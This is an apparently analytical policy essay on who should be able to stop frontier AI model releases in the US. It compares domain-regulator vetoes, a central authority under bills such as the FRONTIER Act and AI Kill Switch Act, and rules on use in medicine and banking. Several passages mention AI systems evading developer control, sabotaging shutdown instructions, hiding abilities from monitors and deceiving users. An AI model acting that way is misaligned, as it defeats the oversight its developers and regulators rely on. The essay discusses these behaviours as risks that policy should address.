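The licence would have come in tiers. A low-risk model might qualify for open release, while a more dangerous one might be restricted to vetted customers or limited public use. Tern could have received a licence that covered its thirty partners but not the publication of its weights.

The senators proposed four options for who would issue the licences: the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy, a new agency, or an interagency body modelled on the committee of federal departments that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. The interagency body would come closest to giving domain regulators a shared veto, although the senators did not specify whether one member could block a licence. Whichever body was chosen would employ AI scientists and specialists in biological, chemical,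 cyber and nuclear security, possibly on loan from other agencies.

By December 2024 the same four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, had settled on a single office. Their *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have put an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, under an official with national security experience who would conduct the reviews before deployment. The office would have coordinated with the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, among other agencies, and each would have had to lend it at least one employee for a year or more.

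Senator Mark Warner's bill would create a similar arrangement, an AI Risk Board inside NIST with members chosen by several officials, including the director of CISA (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the bill's main duty on developers would be to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. In both cases, senators accepted that domain expertise matters and so brought experts or their nominees into a central body.

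The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, found the 2024 framework too narrow. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI warned that autonomous systems could escape control and cause a catastrophe even when their users meant well. This challenges the premise that harms belong to particular fields, because no existing domain regulator specialises in loss of control.

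### From knowing the harm to having the last word

A bank supervisor knows how banks fail, which is a good reason to trust its estimate of what Tern could do to a bank. It is a weaker reason to let the supervisor decide whether anybody may use Tern, because that decision also depends on what the model could do for hospitals and software companies, about which the supervisor has no special knowledge. The supervisor's expertise more directly supports a binding finding of fact. The supervisor would determine how dangerous Tern was to banks, and the central authority would have to accept that finding when it considered the release as a whole.

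A defender of the veto can reply that a binding finding would change little. An authority that accepted the finding could still conclude that the risk was worth taking, and it would face the most pressure to do so when the models were most valuable. Requiring it to publish its reasons would make this harder but not prevent it.

The review office could also overrule experts on loan from other agencies. A biologist from the Department of Health and Human Services could explain how a model might help someone make a virus more transmissible. If the head of the office approved the model anyway, the biologist's department would still have to respond to an outbreak. The case for adding a veto to expert advice therefore depends on how often a decision-maker would disregard good advice. The American experience with frontier models is too short to show this, and no public account of the June disputes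 shows anyone ignoring advice from a health, banking or energy regulator.

### Whether regulators would refuse too much

A regulator with a veto would be blamed more for approving a dangerous model than for refusing a useful one. Congress would demand an explanation if the regulator approved Tern and a bank collapsed, but few people would blame the regulator if it refused Tern and criminals later attacked a hospital through a flaw that Tern would have found. An agency that wanted to avoid criticism might therefore wrongly refuse many models to avoid approving a single dangerous one.

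Defenders of a veto can point to thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. The FDA refused to approve it after other countries had approved it, and according to the AI Now Institute, that refusal helped justify giving the agency wider powers. The case shows how valuable a refusal can be, but not how many useful drugs the agency has kept from patients.

A better reply is that regulators also face pressure to approve. Companies know what a delay costs them, and they complain to Congress. A 1992 law required drug companies to help pay for reviews, and the later 21st Century Cures Act created faster routes to approval in response to pressure from industry and Congress. AI Now worries that the fees give companies too much influence over their regulator. AI developers would be at least as well placed as drug companies to object to a refusal.

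The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects any agency with power over releases to suffer from industry capture and political interference. An agency could be both captured and too cautious if it approved established companies' models and refused those of their smaller rivals. AI Now concedes that the FDA's requirements have reduced competition. Cato also complains that nobody knows what made the models withheld in 2026 too dangerous, or what would have made them safe enough. A statute with published standards could fix this, but it would not stop capture.

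Defenders could also propose that each regulator weigh benefits against risks, as the FDA does with drugs. This works for the FDA because a drug's benefits and dangers both concern health, but Tern's danger to banks and its value to hospitals fall in different fields. A banking regulator that counted benefits in every field would have to judge medicine and software security, even though the case for letting it decide rests on its knowledge of banks. The 2024 framework avoided this problem by having reviewers consider only safeguards against the four risks it covered, although its tiers would have let them restrict a model without refusing it outright.

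## The case for one deciding authority advised by domain regulators

Supporters of a central AI authority want one body to weigh Tern's effects on every field and to ask a bank supervisor only about banks.

Suppose a new model makes a serious attack on the banking system more likely, but also helps hospitals find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. If a bank supervisor and a health regulator each have a veto, either can block the model if it expects more harm than good in its own field, even if the release would make the country safer overall. A single authority can compare the two effects and look for a condition that keeps most of the benefit, such as giving hospitals access first.

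A central authority would also need only one testing team. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom were senior AI officials at the NSA and NIST, describe people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource. Most of them work for companies, and five agencies with their own testing teams would compete for the few who might leave. This is a better argument for one laboratory than for one decision-maker, though, because several agencies could share test results and still decide separately.

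The remaining advantages are a single deadline and a single set of reasons for the decision. A developer would know who owed it an answer and when. If the decision turned out badly, Congress and the courts would know which agency to question. No agency could leave an awkward refusal to another.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill of this kind is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could stop a model, and a new Under Secretary for AI Security would write most of the rules.

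The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a small, capable model like OpenAI's o1-mini could fall outside the bill.

A *catastrophic risk* under the bill has to meet a test of scale and a test of cause. The scale is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

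- it gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

If thousands of copies of Tern sold shares in a panic and the market crashed, the definition would not cover it, because lost share value does not count as property damage and ordinary selling does not meet the test of cause. The definition therefore covers much of what a biosecurity agency worries about, but not bad lending or unreliable medical advice.

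#### Licensed verifiers

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Supporters of a central authority want it to make this comparison, but under the bill a private firm would make it first.

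Verifiers would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. A company would have fourteen days to answer a verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the answer was adequate. The bill sets penalties for failing to answer, but none specifically for rejecting the advice. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

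None of this requires approval before release. A developer must publish a report on a new model, but may do so on the day it deploys the model. Third Way objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. Tern's developer could publish the report and the weights together, and an order issued the next morning would be too late to stop the weights from getting out.

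#### Emergency orders

The Secretary could still act before a release after learning of a danger in time. The process has four stages.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger leaves no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
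2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within thirty days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, but can choose the hearing officer.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with a written finding and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, by making a new finding.
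4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order normally stays in force during the case.

An order can apply to particular users, uses or forms of access, which makes it more flexible than a plain refusal. For example, the Secretary could let Tern's thirty partners keep the model while forbidding the developer to publish its weights.

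The bill limits the Secretary's power, but the limits start late. A model could be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to renew an order. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. The June 2026 export-control order lasted less than three weeks, and a shutdown of that length could begin and end under this bill without a judge examining the evidence. Congress would at least receive a copy of the order within three days.

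### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 makes these orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal agency or official, including the president, may limit a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law can authorise such a limit only if it expressly refers to the section. A developer could sue to stop an agency that acted outside the section. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes the clause in the same broad terms.

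This clause conflicts with domain vetoes on those grounds. Suppose Congress passed the bill and a second law letting a biosecurity agency refuse models that could help someone make a pathogen. If the agency refused Tern because the danger was imminent and catastrophic, the refusal would be unenforceable unless the second law mentioned the first. The same would apply to a binding condition, because the clause also covers "conditioning" a model's deployment. The agency could still give advice or object publicly.

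The clause does not cover other grounds, so it would not stop Congress from letting a bank supervisor block a model over unfair lending, though the bill creates no such power. The conflict is therefore sharpest in biosecurity and cybersecurity, and the case for a veto is strongest in biosecurity because of the irreversible harms.

How much the clause forbids depends on the word "imminent", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material, a Secretary could argue that almost any dangerous model presents one now, though a court might insist on a real emergency. The broader reading would shift power from other agencies to the Secretary. It might even affect rules on use. If a bank supervisor told every bank to stop using Tern because of an imminent attack, the developer could argue that the order limited the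 model's deployment.

The clause would protect developers from a repeat of June, when Commerce used a law written for another purpose. But an administration could try to get around the clause by giving a different reason, such as keeping a technology from foreign competitors.

### The advisers missing from the bill

The bill gives domain regulators no role in these decisions. Before making a finding, the Secretary must consult one official, the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints and can overrule. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks would advise only on granting and revoking verifiers' licences. The Attorney General could enforce the Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive reports, and the Government Accountability Office would study the market for verifiers.

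The FRONTIER Act proposes one deciding authority without the domain advisers that would make the idea most convincing. It does not name the FDA, FERC or any bank supervisor, though they could comment on draft rules, as anyone can, and the Secretary could ask them for advice. A verifier could also hire specialists.

Congress could fix this fairly easily. The Secretary already has to give written reasons for a final order, and an amendment could require the Secretary to ask the responsible regulator for its view and respond to it in the same document. The Secretary could skip this step for provisional orders when there is no time.

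The Secretary is harder to hold to account for doing nothing than for stopping a model. The bill requires the Secretary to give reasons for stopping a model, but not for leaving one on the market after a verifier has referred it. The Secretary's twice-yearly report to Congress would cover orders issued, renewed, rescinded and expired, but would not have to list decisions not to issue one. A developer could contest a wrongful refusal, but if the Secretary missed a danger, there might be no public record of it until the harm occurred.

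### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, comes closer to one decision-maker with advisers. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would decide after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill followed a hack by a rogue OpenAI model.

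The power begins only after an incident outside testing. An incident would qualify if a model behaved in a way its developer did not intend and killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in economic damage. It would also qualify if a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its abilities from a monitor, or pursued a goal nobody gave it. Homeland Security therefore could not use the bill to stop Tern's release on the basis of a laboratory report, however frightening the result.

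The bill initially covers companies that offer a model through a service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and the request would fail if the department did not reply within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington without waiting for a second order, so judges could get involved sooner than under the FRONTIER Act.

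The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. The FRONTIER Act includes loss of control among the causes of catastrophic risk, and its exclusivity clause requires any other law to refer to it by name, which the Kill Switch Act does not do. A developer that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that only the Commerce Secretary had the power to issue it.

Neither bill was close to becoming law in the autumn. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

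### A watchdog under the Securities and Exchange Commission

The administration considered putting the authority outside government. In July 2026, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plan was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the stockbrokers' regulator that Demis Hassabis also used as a template. Companies had complained that officials were making up the rules as they went along.

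Under Hassabis's proposal, published the same week, independent technical experts would review models, and federal agencies and national laboratories would help write tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of deploying them in the United States. Submitted models would not necessarily have to pass the tests.

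Bessent's plan was meant to give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards together. That would have involved finance, one of the fields at risk, but through the banks rather than their supervisors, and Bloomberg mentioned no similar role for hospitals or power companies. The SEC's own role was also unclear. A draft executive order circulated inside the administration and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

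Industry funding is the obvious weakness of self-regulatory bodies. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to the funding of credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but public members can have conflicts of interest too. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for such bodies but opposes using them to replace public oversight.

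Nguyen and colleagues propose separating the jobs of defining what counts as safe, building shared testing equipment, and evaluating models. AI companies could fund the equipment but not the work of defining safety. This would divide influence over a central system without giving a second agency a veto.

### How two think tanks would divide the work

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* rejects a single AI lead because the agencies do different things. It proposes that Congress define each agency's job. The federal testing centre at NIST would review models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, could restrict a model only after a written finding from the centre. CISA would supply threat information. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would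 expire after thirty days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

Third Way wants to require either the testing centre or licensed verifiers to judge models before release. The reviewers would consult the intelligence agencies, Homeland Security and other agencies with relevant classified information. Third Way admits that a decision by the executive branch invites interference from the White House, and that verifiers paid by AI companies could approve models without proper scrutiny. It also warns that frontier models appear every few months while government agencies can take years to act, a problem that one central authority could also have.

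| Design | Who could stop a model | Required or planned advice | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Commerce's own Under Secretary | At any time, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Commerce Secretary and Director of National Intelligence | After a serious incident |
| Hassabis's standards body | Unsettled | Federal agencies and national laboratories help write the tests | Review before release |
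| Atlantic Council | Bureau of Industry and Security, with a finding from the testing centre | CISA, on threats | After deployment |
| Third Way | Testing centre or licensed verifiers | Intelligence agencies, Homeland Security and others | Before release |

Of the agencies these designs name, CISA is the closest to a domain regulator. The designs draw mostly on security agencies, and a medicines or banking regulator would usually need an invitation to take part.

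### Pressure on a single decision-maker

A president who controls the one deciding authority controls the whole decision. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor his family had invested in, or secretly demanding changes to what a model may say. Nobody has reported either happening, but the think tank points to the Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which was already in court when Commerce imposed the export controls.

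Third Way adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable 5 but received no similar order. This suggests favouritism but does not prove it, because the report that alarmed officials concerned a way around Fable's safeguards. Even so, an adviser to major laboratories described them as "walking on eggshells", in a Politico report relayed by PYMNTS, and industry representatives said they feared export controls if they pressed the White House for answers.

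The Center for American Progress still thinks the government may need a temporary power to restrict models. It wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override a restriction. The FRONTIER Act provides disclosure and access to the courts, though it delays ordinary court review. Although the act has no congressional override, its public orders would improve on the administration's unpublished framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models that framework covered.

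A law that named the Commerce Secretary would not keep the White House out. Reuters relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the testing centre about six months before October. The centre's director had lasted only days in April, and his replacement left after a few months. ABC News, citing two former officials, described an informal reporting line to the White House. This shows how easily an office's real chain of command can differ from its legal one, though it does not show that anyone changed a test result. The FRONTIER Act protects neither the Secretary nor the Under Secretary from dismissal.

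Companies could also capture the verifiers. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned the company and recommended an adequate remedy. But the bill shields verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so an injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct. That protection would make it less risky for a verifier to be too lenient in order to keep a client.

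### Whether more vetoes would restrain the pressure

Whether extra vetoes help depends on what the president or a company wants. They would help if a president wanted to force through a friend's dangerous model, because any one agency with a veto could resist the pressure and block the release.

If five regulators each had a veto, a president who wanted to punish a rival by blocking a safe model could try all five and would need only one to cooperate. The Cato Institute expects an AI approval body to punish companies that are out of political favour, and cites the FDA as a regulator that politics has already affected. A competitor that wanted to delay a release could also lobby each of the five.

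Under the Atlantic Council's design, two offices would have to agree before the government could restrict a model. This makes it harder to punish a developer, but also easier for a dangerous model to stay on the market. The design protects against punishment less than it appears to, because both offices answer to the Secretary of Commerce.

The known disputes of 2026 were about officials restricting models, and extra vetoes would have given them more ways to do it. This favors a single authority, but not decisively, because officials who quietly let a dangerous model through would leave less evidence. If a president wants such a model released and all the agency heads can lose their jobs for refusing, five vetoes may be little more of a restraint than one.

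Making regulators' advice public could provide some of the same protection as a veto without giving anyone a new power to block releases. Under the FRONTIER Act, congressional committees would already receive each emergency order. Congress could require the Secretary to send them the responsible regulator's written opinion too, including when the Secretary decides not to act. A regulator afraid of dismissal might soften its opinion, but if it did write a clear warning, the Secretary could not ignore it without the committees knowing.

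## The case for regulating uses instead of model releases

A domain veto and a central AI authority would both have officials judge Tern before anyone knew what people would do with it. Under the third position, the developer could release Tern freely, and regulators would control how hospitals, banks and utilities used it.

The harm a model's mistake does depends on where the model is used. If Tern invents a number in a draft memo at a bank, an employee will probably correct it, but if it does so while setting a drug dose, a patient could die. An official reviewing the release would have to weigh all such uses, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But a health regulator looking at a dosing tool can find out who relies on it, who checks it and what happens when it is wrong.

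Domain regulators already have power over many of these users. The FDA can keep a dosing tool off the market, and examiners can inspect a bank. A utility that connected Tern to the high-voltage grid would still have to meet FERC-approved cybersecurity standards.

Rules on use are also narrower than a veto. Suppose a bank supervisor fears that Tern will trade badly in a panic. Vetoing the release would deny hospitals a tool for finding flaws in their software. The supervisor could reduce the same danger by requiring banks to have a person approve every trade, and hospitals could still use Tern.

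### When software becomes a medical device

Under American law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA can infer that intention from labels and advertising. Tern would not be a device if its developer sold it as a general assistant, even though it could discuss a patient's symptoms. But a company that built software on Tern to read X-rays would be selling a medical device.

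Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), both by law firms, describe the exclusion for some software that supports clinical decisions. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not process medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
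2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The exclusion does not cover advice to patients. FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers that meets the definition of a device.

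The same guidance relaxed the third condition. Since 2022 the FDA had treated software as a device if it gave the user one specific answer instead of a list of options, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The agency now intends not to enforce its rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the other conditions are met. Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate".

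A product built on Tern might well fail to meet the fourth condition. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that when a language model explains its advice, the explanation is just more output, not a record of how the model reached the advice. The model may also cite a real paper that does not support the claim. If the FDA agreed, it would have authority over most clinical products that run on such models. But a doctor can often check advice against a guideline without knowing how the software produced it, and the agency might accept that.

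### The FDA's paper on generative AI

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, an official told MedTech Dive. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper and sets no policy. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

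The FDA suggests rating each function by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A tool that explains a cholesterol result would rank low on both, while one that adjusts a patient's insulin without supervision would rank high.

The range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test in the usual way, so the FDA is considering an approach based on how doctors qualify. The device would first undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. The maker would then confirm that it worked in practice. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes several ways to do this, such as running the device silently alongside clinicians.

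The FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device" and not the foundation model alone, according to an agency paper quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). This supports the case for regulating uses, because an agency that might hold a veto over Tern is planning to judge the products built on it. The paper covers only devices, though, so the FDA has not taken a position on whether someone else should review releases.

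A weakness of this approach that its supporters need to address is that a device maker may know little about the underlying model, and the model's developer can change it after the device goes on sale. The FDA has suggested that developers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use. If Tern's developer declined to file, the device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe.

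Hospitals do not want to check AI tools themselves either. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Regulators who control use may therefore need to make developers disclose information, which would still be a much weaker power than a veto over releases.

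Patients who consult a general chatbot directly are mostly outside this system. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) found that two popular models of the time readily gave the kind of advice that would make software a medical device, despite instructions to stay within the FDA's rules. Martin argues in *AI in Medicine* that the FDA should act against ChatGPT Health as an unregulated device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. The FDA could do that without controlling the release of the underlying model. Such action would be harder to justify against a plain version of Tern that made no medical claims.

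### How examiners judge a bank's use of AI

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use what the administration now calls "Super Intelligence". OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) applies the term to the technologies that federal law had called artificial intelligence, so it includes simple fraud filters as well as Tern.

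The OCC suggests classifying risk by the possible consequences, the authority a bank gives the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by the technology's sophistication. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. An examiner would start with what the bank allows Tern to do, whereas a release review would mostly measure Tern's capabilities.

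A bank that used Tern to write memos might need few controls. If the bank let Tern place trades, it might have a person approve each trade, or have someone monitor the trading and step in if needed. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other things a bank may consider, including whether it can reverse a decision and how it would suspend a failing system.

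The OCC's framework contains no enforceable standards, and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Its force comes from older law, which requires banks to obey lending and consumer protection rules whatever software they use and allows the OCC to order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. Harker (2026) likewise argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

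A regulator that examines banks one at a time can still miss a danger they share. Even if each bank sets sensible limits on Tern's trading, thousands of copies of Tern could sell the same shares on the same morning.

### Supervising the companies that supply banks

The EU and the UK have given financial regulators some power over technology suppliers, because many firms can depend on the same supplier. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, the European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can jointly designate a supplier as critical. They base this on how much financial firms depend on the supplier and how hard it would be to replace.

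One of the three authorities then oversees the supplier. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and make recommendations. A supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection risks daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The supplier can reject a recommendation if it explains why, but national supervisors can then, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts.

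DORA can apply to a model developer. Access to Tern over the internet would be a continuing digital service, so the authorities could designate its developer once enough financial firms depended on it. Their first list, published in November 2025, named nineteen suppliers. It included a cloud subsidiary of Google, which also builds frontier models, but no company whose main business is building them. The law gives the authorities much less power over a developer that publishes weights. A bank that ran a free copy on its own computers would probably receive no continuing service from the developer, although the bank would still have to manage the risk.

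The first rules under Britain's critical third parties regime also took effect in January 2025. A designated company must test how it would cope with severe disruption, assess its own compliance every year and safely manage changes to its services, which could include replacing Tern with a newer model. The Treasury can also designate a model developer, but it has been slow to use the regime. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised it for not having designated any companies and pressed it to include major AI and cloud companies.

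Neither regime lets regulators stop a release. At most, they can cut a developer off from its financial customers. They would also usually be too late to act on a new supplier, because designation depends on how much firms already rely on it. A designated company might delay a model to avoid losing every bank in Europe as a customer, but that threat would have little effect on a developer that planned to give the weights away.

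### Objections to any pre-approval

Castro opposes government approval of models, whichever agency grants it, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. He rejects the comparison with medicines because a drug acts on the body, whereas he considers a model an information product, closer to software or speech. American law usually punishes harmful speech afterwards rather than requiring permission first.

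This comparison works better for Tern's abilities that are close to speech, such as writing an essay, than for others, such as breaking into a hospital's network on a user's instructions.

Castro also objects to the delay that reviews would cause. He writes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while developers often build models in months. This is a good reason to avoid open-ended reviews, but a weaker objection to a review with a thirty-day limit.

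His point about foreign models is harder to answer. If American officials blocked Tern, criminals could look for similar abilities in a model whose weights a foreign company had published. A veto might then only delay them. Even a few months' delay could be valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to repair software, as the members of Project Glasswing set out to do with Mythos.

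Castro and the Cato Institute both worry that officials could abuse power over model releases for political ends. Castro notes that Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department would have looked very different if officials could easily have held up all of the company's commercial releases. Cato thinks retaliation is especially likely against a product that people use to express themselves.

The Cato Institute opposes an FDA-style regime, but it considers the White House's informal process worse in some ways than formal licensing, under which an agency must give public, technical reasons and allow appeals. It doesn't want to leave all dangerous models to the market, and it wants Congress to pass a statute that covers only significant risks and limits the regulators' power.

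### Regulating the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan dislike rules triggered by a model's features, but they don't think regulating uses is enough either. They point to HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on people's access to jobs or services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media.

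They also argue that users cannot deal with some of the most serious risks. If Tern learned during training to deceive people, a hospital using it would have little chance of finding out, and might itself be deceived. The developer is in a much better position to check for this.

One alternative is to regulate any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Approving each product makes more sense for medicines, because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

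A covered company might have to report dangerous new abilities at regular intervals, appoint a chief risk officer or hire independent auditors for risky decisions. Such rules could cover dangers that a release review would miss, such as a spy stealing the company's methods or the company using an unreleased model to trade. Officials also wouldn't have to decide whether an updated Tern was a new model.

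This fits well with regulating uses. The developer would answer for dangers that only it can find, and the FDA and bank examiners would answer for what happens in their fields. But it doesn't rule out control over releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be, and they describe options ranging from disclosure to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear power plants. A regulator at the strict end could well have the power to hold back a model.

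### A criminal whom nobody supervises

Suppose someone downloads Tern's weights, removes the safeguards and uses the model to attack hospitals or to work on a virus. Rules for regulated users would not stop this person, because they cover only those who, for example, hold a banking licence, sell medical devices or run power stations. Company-based rules might not help either if the model came from a small developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" for dangerous models that are well behind the frontier.

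Defenders of regulating uses can first point out that breaking into a hospital's computers and making a biological weapon are already serious crimes. The threat of prison deters people who expect to be caught, but it does much less to deter an attacker in a country that won't extradite them or a terrorist who expects to die.

In biology, governments can control materials as well. Someone who wants to make a virus needs equipment and either a sample or custom-made DNA, however good Tern's instructions are. The United States registers laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, and companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer. These controls work whichever model gave the advice, including a foreign one that no American agency could veto. They fail if a supplier doesn't check, or if someone uses a pathogen that isn't on a list. Cybersecurity has no real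 equivalent, because an attacker needs little more than a computer.

The main answer to cyberattacks is better defence. Castro points out that criminals already exploit old equipment and unpatched software without advanced AI, and would rather fix those weaknesses than suppress the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect defenders to need frontier models themselves, in which case wrongly vetoing a release would also be dangerous.

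If the developer published Tern's weights on the first day, attackers would get them at the same time as hospitals. Tern might take an hour to find a flaw that a hospital with old equipment and few engineers would need months to repair. A staged release to vetted partners can give defenders the head start they need.

Company-based rules could also require the developer to watch for criminal use and close accounts, but only while Tern is available as a service.

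Regulating uses addresses most of the concerns of medicines and banking regulators, because they mainly care about what hospitals and banks do. The case is much weaker for cyberattacks and biological weapons, particularly when a developer publishes a model's weights. A developer may choose to give defenders early access to a model, but a government that required this would be regulating the release.

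## Whether a general-purpose model can be approved like a drug, a reactor or a bank

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton called in October 2026 for an AI approval system modelled on the FDA's. In the United States, a company already needs a regulator's permission before it can sell a new drug, start up a nuclear power reactor or open a national bank. These three regimes differ in what they approve and what evidence they require, so some parts would suit a model like Tern much better than others.

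### A new drug

Federal law forbids selling a new drug across state lines without approval (govinfo, *New drugs*). The applicant must submit full reports of its investigations into whether the drug is safe and works.

Congress built the FDA's veto over new drugs in stages. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine that contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. After the thalidomide disaster, a 1962 law gave the agency 180 days and required companies to show that their drugs worked.

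The process now has five main steps.

1. The company tests the drug on animals and applies to begin human trials. The FDA has up to 30 days to review the plan.
2. The company usually runs three phases of trials. The first looks for toxic effects, mostly in healthy volunteers, and the others test safety and effectiveness in patients. A single phase can take from a few months to four years.
3. The company submits its results, manufacturing data and proposed label. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review.
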